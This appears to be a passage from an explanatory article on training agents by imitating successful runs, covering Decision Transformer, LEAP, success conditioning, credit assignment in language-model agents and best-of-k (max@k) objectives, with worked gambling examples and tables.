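In the simple test, Decision Transformer with the highest target crashed every time the leading car braked. The CARLA results are less clear. With the highest target, Decision Transformer varied widely between training runs, but on Leaderboard it still did better than copying all the recorded runs. SPLT came second in both CARLA tests, behind the value-based method in one and Decision Transformer with a hand-picked target in the other. But picking a good target requires trial drives or prior knowledge of the roads, which an agent learning from a fixed record may not have.

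### What LEAP's test leaves open

*Planning with Sequence Models through Iterative Energy Minimization* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner called LEAP. It learns from near-optimal demonstrations how probable each action is given the actions before and after it. It then improves a plan by repeatedly replacing actions with more probable ones. A plan has low "energy" when each of its actions is probable given the others.

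Chen and colleagues tested LEAP in two simulated mazes where a turn failed 20% of the time and the agent did something else at random. LEAP succeeded in 57.5% of attempts in the smaller maze and 33.3% in the larger one, compared with 30.8% and 28.3% for Decision Transformer.

Most of this difference may have nothing to do with chance. Without failing turns, LEAP led Decision Transformer by 62.5% to 46.5% in the smaller maze and by 42.5% to 22.0% in the larger one. Adding failing turns widened its lead in the smaller maze but reduced it from about 20 percentage points to 5 in the larger one. The test included no other systems. A wrong turn in these mazes is usually easy to correct, and they contained no tempting gamble that loses on average.

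Chen and colleagues argue that LEAP avoids the problem found by Paster and colleagues, but they assume that successful actions dominate the data. LEAP's energy measures how typical a plan is of the demonstrations. If lucky gambles were common in the demonstrations, the planner could treat them as good plans.

### When copying success is an improvement

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that copying successful runs can be sound. Suppose each run either succeeds or fails. Let Q(a) be the probability of success after action a, and V the overall success rate in the record. An agent that copies the successful runs takes action a with probability π₀(a) × Q(a) / V. If it makes only one choice, its new success rate is

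Σ π₀(a) × Q(a)² / V = V + Var(Q) / V

where Var(Q) is the variance of the success rates across the recorded agent's actions. A variance can't be negative, so copying never lowers the success rate. Russo proves that this also holds for runs with many steps, provided that the agent learns the proportions exactly.

The improvement can be tiny. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the recorded agent chose them equally often, copying its successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always taking the better action would raise it to 50.5%.

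Russo's result is compatible with the failure in the gambling task. If success means earning exactly 1, copying raises the success rate from 50% to 83%. But this definition treats a loss of 6 like any other failure, and the guarantee doesn't cover the average return.

To improve the average return, Russo suggests rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 and counting each run as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. The more common method is to keep only runs with returns above a threshold. The next table compares the two methods for one round of our example, starting from a record with equal numbers of each option.

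| Runs the agent copies | Keep | Favourable bet | Long shot | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.90 |
| Selected in proportion to final wealth | 37% | 44% | 19% | 1.00 |
| Ending with at least 1 unit | 59% | 35% | 6% | 1.04 |
| Ending with at least 2 units | 0% | 86% | 14% | 1.10 |
| Ending with 5 units | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |

A moderate threshold works better than proportional selection here because it separates good options from bad ones more sharply. The highest threshold selects only the long shot, which does worse than copying every run. Russo finds the same pattern in a simulation with 100 options. One reliably yields about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 but often yield close to 0 or 1. As the threshold rises, the agent at first gets better at finding the reliable option, then shifts towards the volatile ones.

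Proportional selection is slow but can be repeated. If the agent collects new runs with its latest habits before each round, it will make the favourable bet 86% of the time after ten rounds. An agent that repeatedly selects the runs that ended with 5 units never moves away from the long shot.

### Language-model agents

Developers often train language-model agents on successful runs. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to generate several attempts at a task, keep those that solve it, and train the model to imitate them. *Marathoner* (2026) used this method on a large scale. The language model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks with each of three agent programs, and the researchers trained a smaller model on the 40,820 runs that passed a check of the task reward.

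Luck is less of a problem when a model only writes text. Russo points out that adding a word to a text has just one possible result, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of words. If it happens to choose a word that leads to a correct answer, training can make it choose that word again. In an environment with chance events, an agent can copy the actions from a lucky run but, Russo writes, "cannot re-create the luck".

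An agent that searches databases or works with other agents may succeed because of things it can't see or control. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how such agents learn which of their actions mattered, notes that an action may look bad in hindsight even though it was the best choice given what the agent knew. Most current methods score actions by their outcomes and don't address the difference between how an action looks in hindsight and how good a choice it was at the time, much like the subjects in Baron and Hershey's experiments.

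A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. When preparing training data for a model that controls robots, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) took four attempts at each question and favoured questions on which the retained attempts agreed. Agreement is only indirect evidence of good reasoning, because a model can make the same mistake four times.

Another approach is to change one decision and see whether the result changes. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) do this in *Same Luck, Different Choice* for agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. If the final answer is correct, ordinary training rewards every search the agent made, including useless ones. Surio and colleagues rerun the attempt with one decision changed but reuse the random numbers that determined the model's later word choices. The difference between the two results then depends less on luck in the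 later steps.

In their preprint, this reduced the share of decisions that received credit in the wrong direction from 21.7% to 6.9%, compared with reruns that used new random numbers. The average score on seven sets of questions rose from 37.4% to 42.7% for the smaller of two models, and from 42.0% to 46.5% for the larger. Giving the ordinary method twice as much generated text raised its scores only to 38.1% and 42.7%. The search tool always returns the same documents for the same query, so the experiment removes only the luck in the model's own sampling and does not address luck in the world.

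Discarding failed runs also wastes information. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* examined 20 failed runs and found that at most 24% of the steps were mistakes, so it uses a second language model to pick out the steps worth learning from. Training only on successes is a further problem for weak models, because they rarely succeed. *R³L* (2026) reports that one such method scored 0.884 on school mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, but 0.434 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

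Failed runs are especially valuable for learning how the world works. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) keeps them when training a model to predict the results of an agent's actions, because they show what happens after a poor action. Such a model, if trained only on runs that ended with 5 units, would predict that long shots always win.

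Agents can also come to rely on luck because they fail to learn a skill. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests this with a choice between two branches. In the skill branch, the agent gets a reward of about 1 if it takes the right final action after 100 steps. In the luck branch, it gets about the same reward half the time, whatever it does. Agents trained with methods that can't connect the final reward to much earlier decisions choose the luck branch. They may do so without overestimating its value, since an agent that picks its final action at random is also rewarded only half the time in the skill branch.

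### When only the best attempt counts

Sometimes an agent can make several attempts and keep only the best result. A programmer can generate ten versions of a program, test them all and delete nine. The relevant score for k attempts with returns R₁ to Rₖ is then

E[max(R₁, …, Rₖ)]

which researchers call max@k. If each attempt simply succeeds or fails, they call it pass@k. *RSPO* (2025) treats both as risk-seeking objectives for training language models.

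Suppose the agent in our example gets a free new unit for each attempt, plays one round per attempt, and keeps only its best result at the end. The averages are as follows.

| Attempts | Favourable bet every time | Long shot every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 3.26 |

With five or more attempts, the long shot becomes the better option to repeat. The agent averages over chance correctly, but it still favours long shots because a loss no longer lowers its result. When the agent instead keeps the winnings from every round, long shots remain the worst option however many rounds it plays.

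The agent can do better still by adapting. With five attempts, its best plan is to make favourable bets until one wins and then try long shots, which yields 2.86 on average. The best plan that fixes all five choices in advance is to make two favourable bets and take three long shots, which yields 2.58. Once the agent has 2 units, only a long shot can improve its result.

Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* that the best plan for maximising the largest return from k attempts may have to depend on earlier attempts. The agent needs to know only its current situation, its best earlier return and its total so far in the present attempt. That total affects the next choice because the agent keeps only the largest return. They also prove that finding a nearly optimal plan takes about k times as much data as in ordinary reinforcement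 learning, since even a small chance of a large return matters when the agent can try repeatedly.

The search for new scientific or mathematical results often has this structure. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) argues that a method with a very low average score is acceptable if it improves on the best known solution once. *CURIO* (2026) describes an objective that favours high-scoring attempts by weighting each attempt exponentially by its reward. The same weighting made planning by inference too optimistic, but in a search for one good solution, the preference for high results can be deliberate.

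Training a model for its best result over several attempts can make it worse when it gets only one. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) compared models trained for the best of two attempts with models trained for the best of four. The best-of-four models solved more mathematics problems when allowed 256 attempts, but fewer when allowed only one. A developer who deploys such a model without retries has trained it for the wrong objective.

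The objective also requires a reliable way to compare attempts, because each extra attempt gives the agent another chance to pass an imperfect test by luck. If a test wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect programs, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 20 incorrect programs.

Finally, failed attempts must do no lasting harm. A driving system can try 20 routes through a simulated junction and keep the best because the crashes hurt nobody, but on a real road it makes one attempt and cannot undo a crash.
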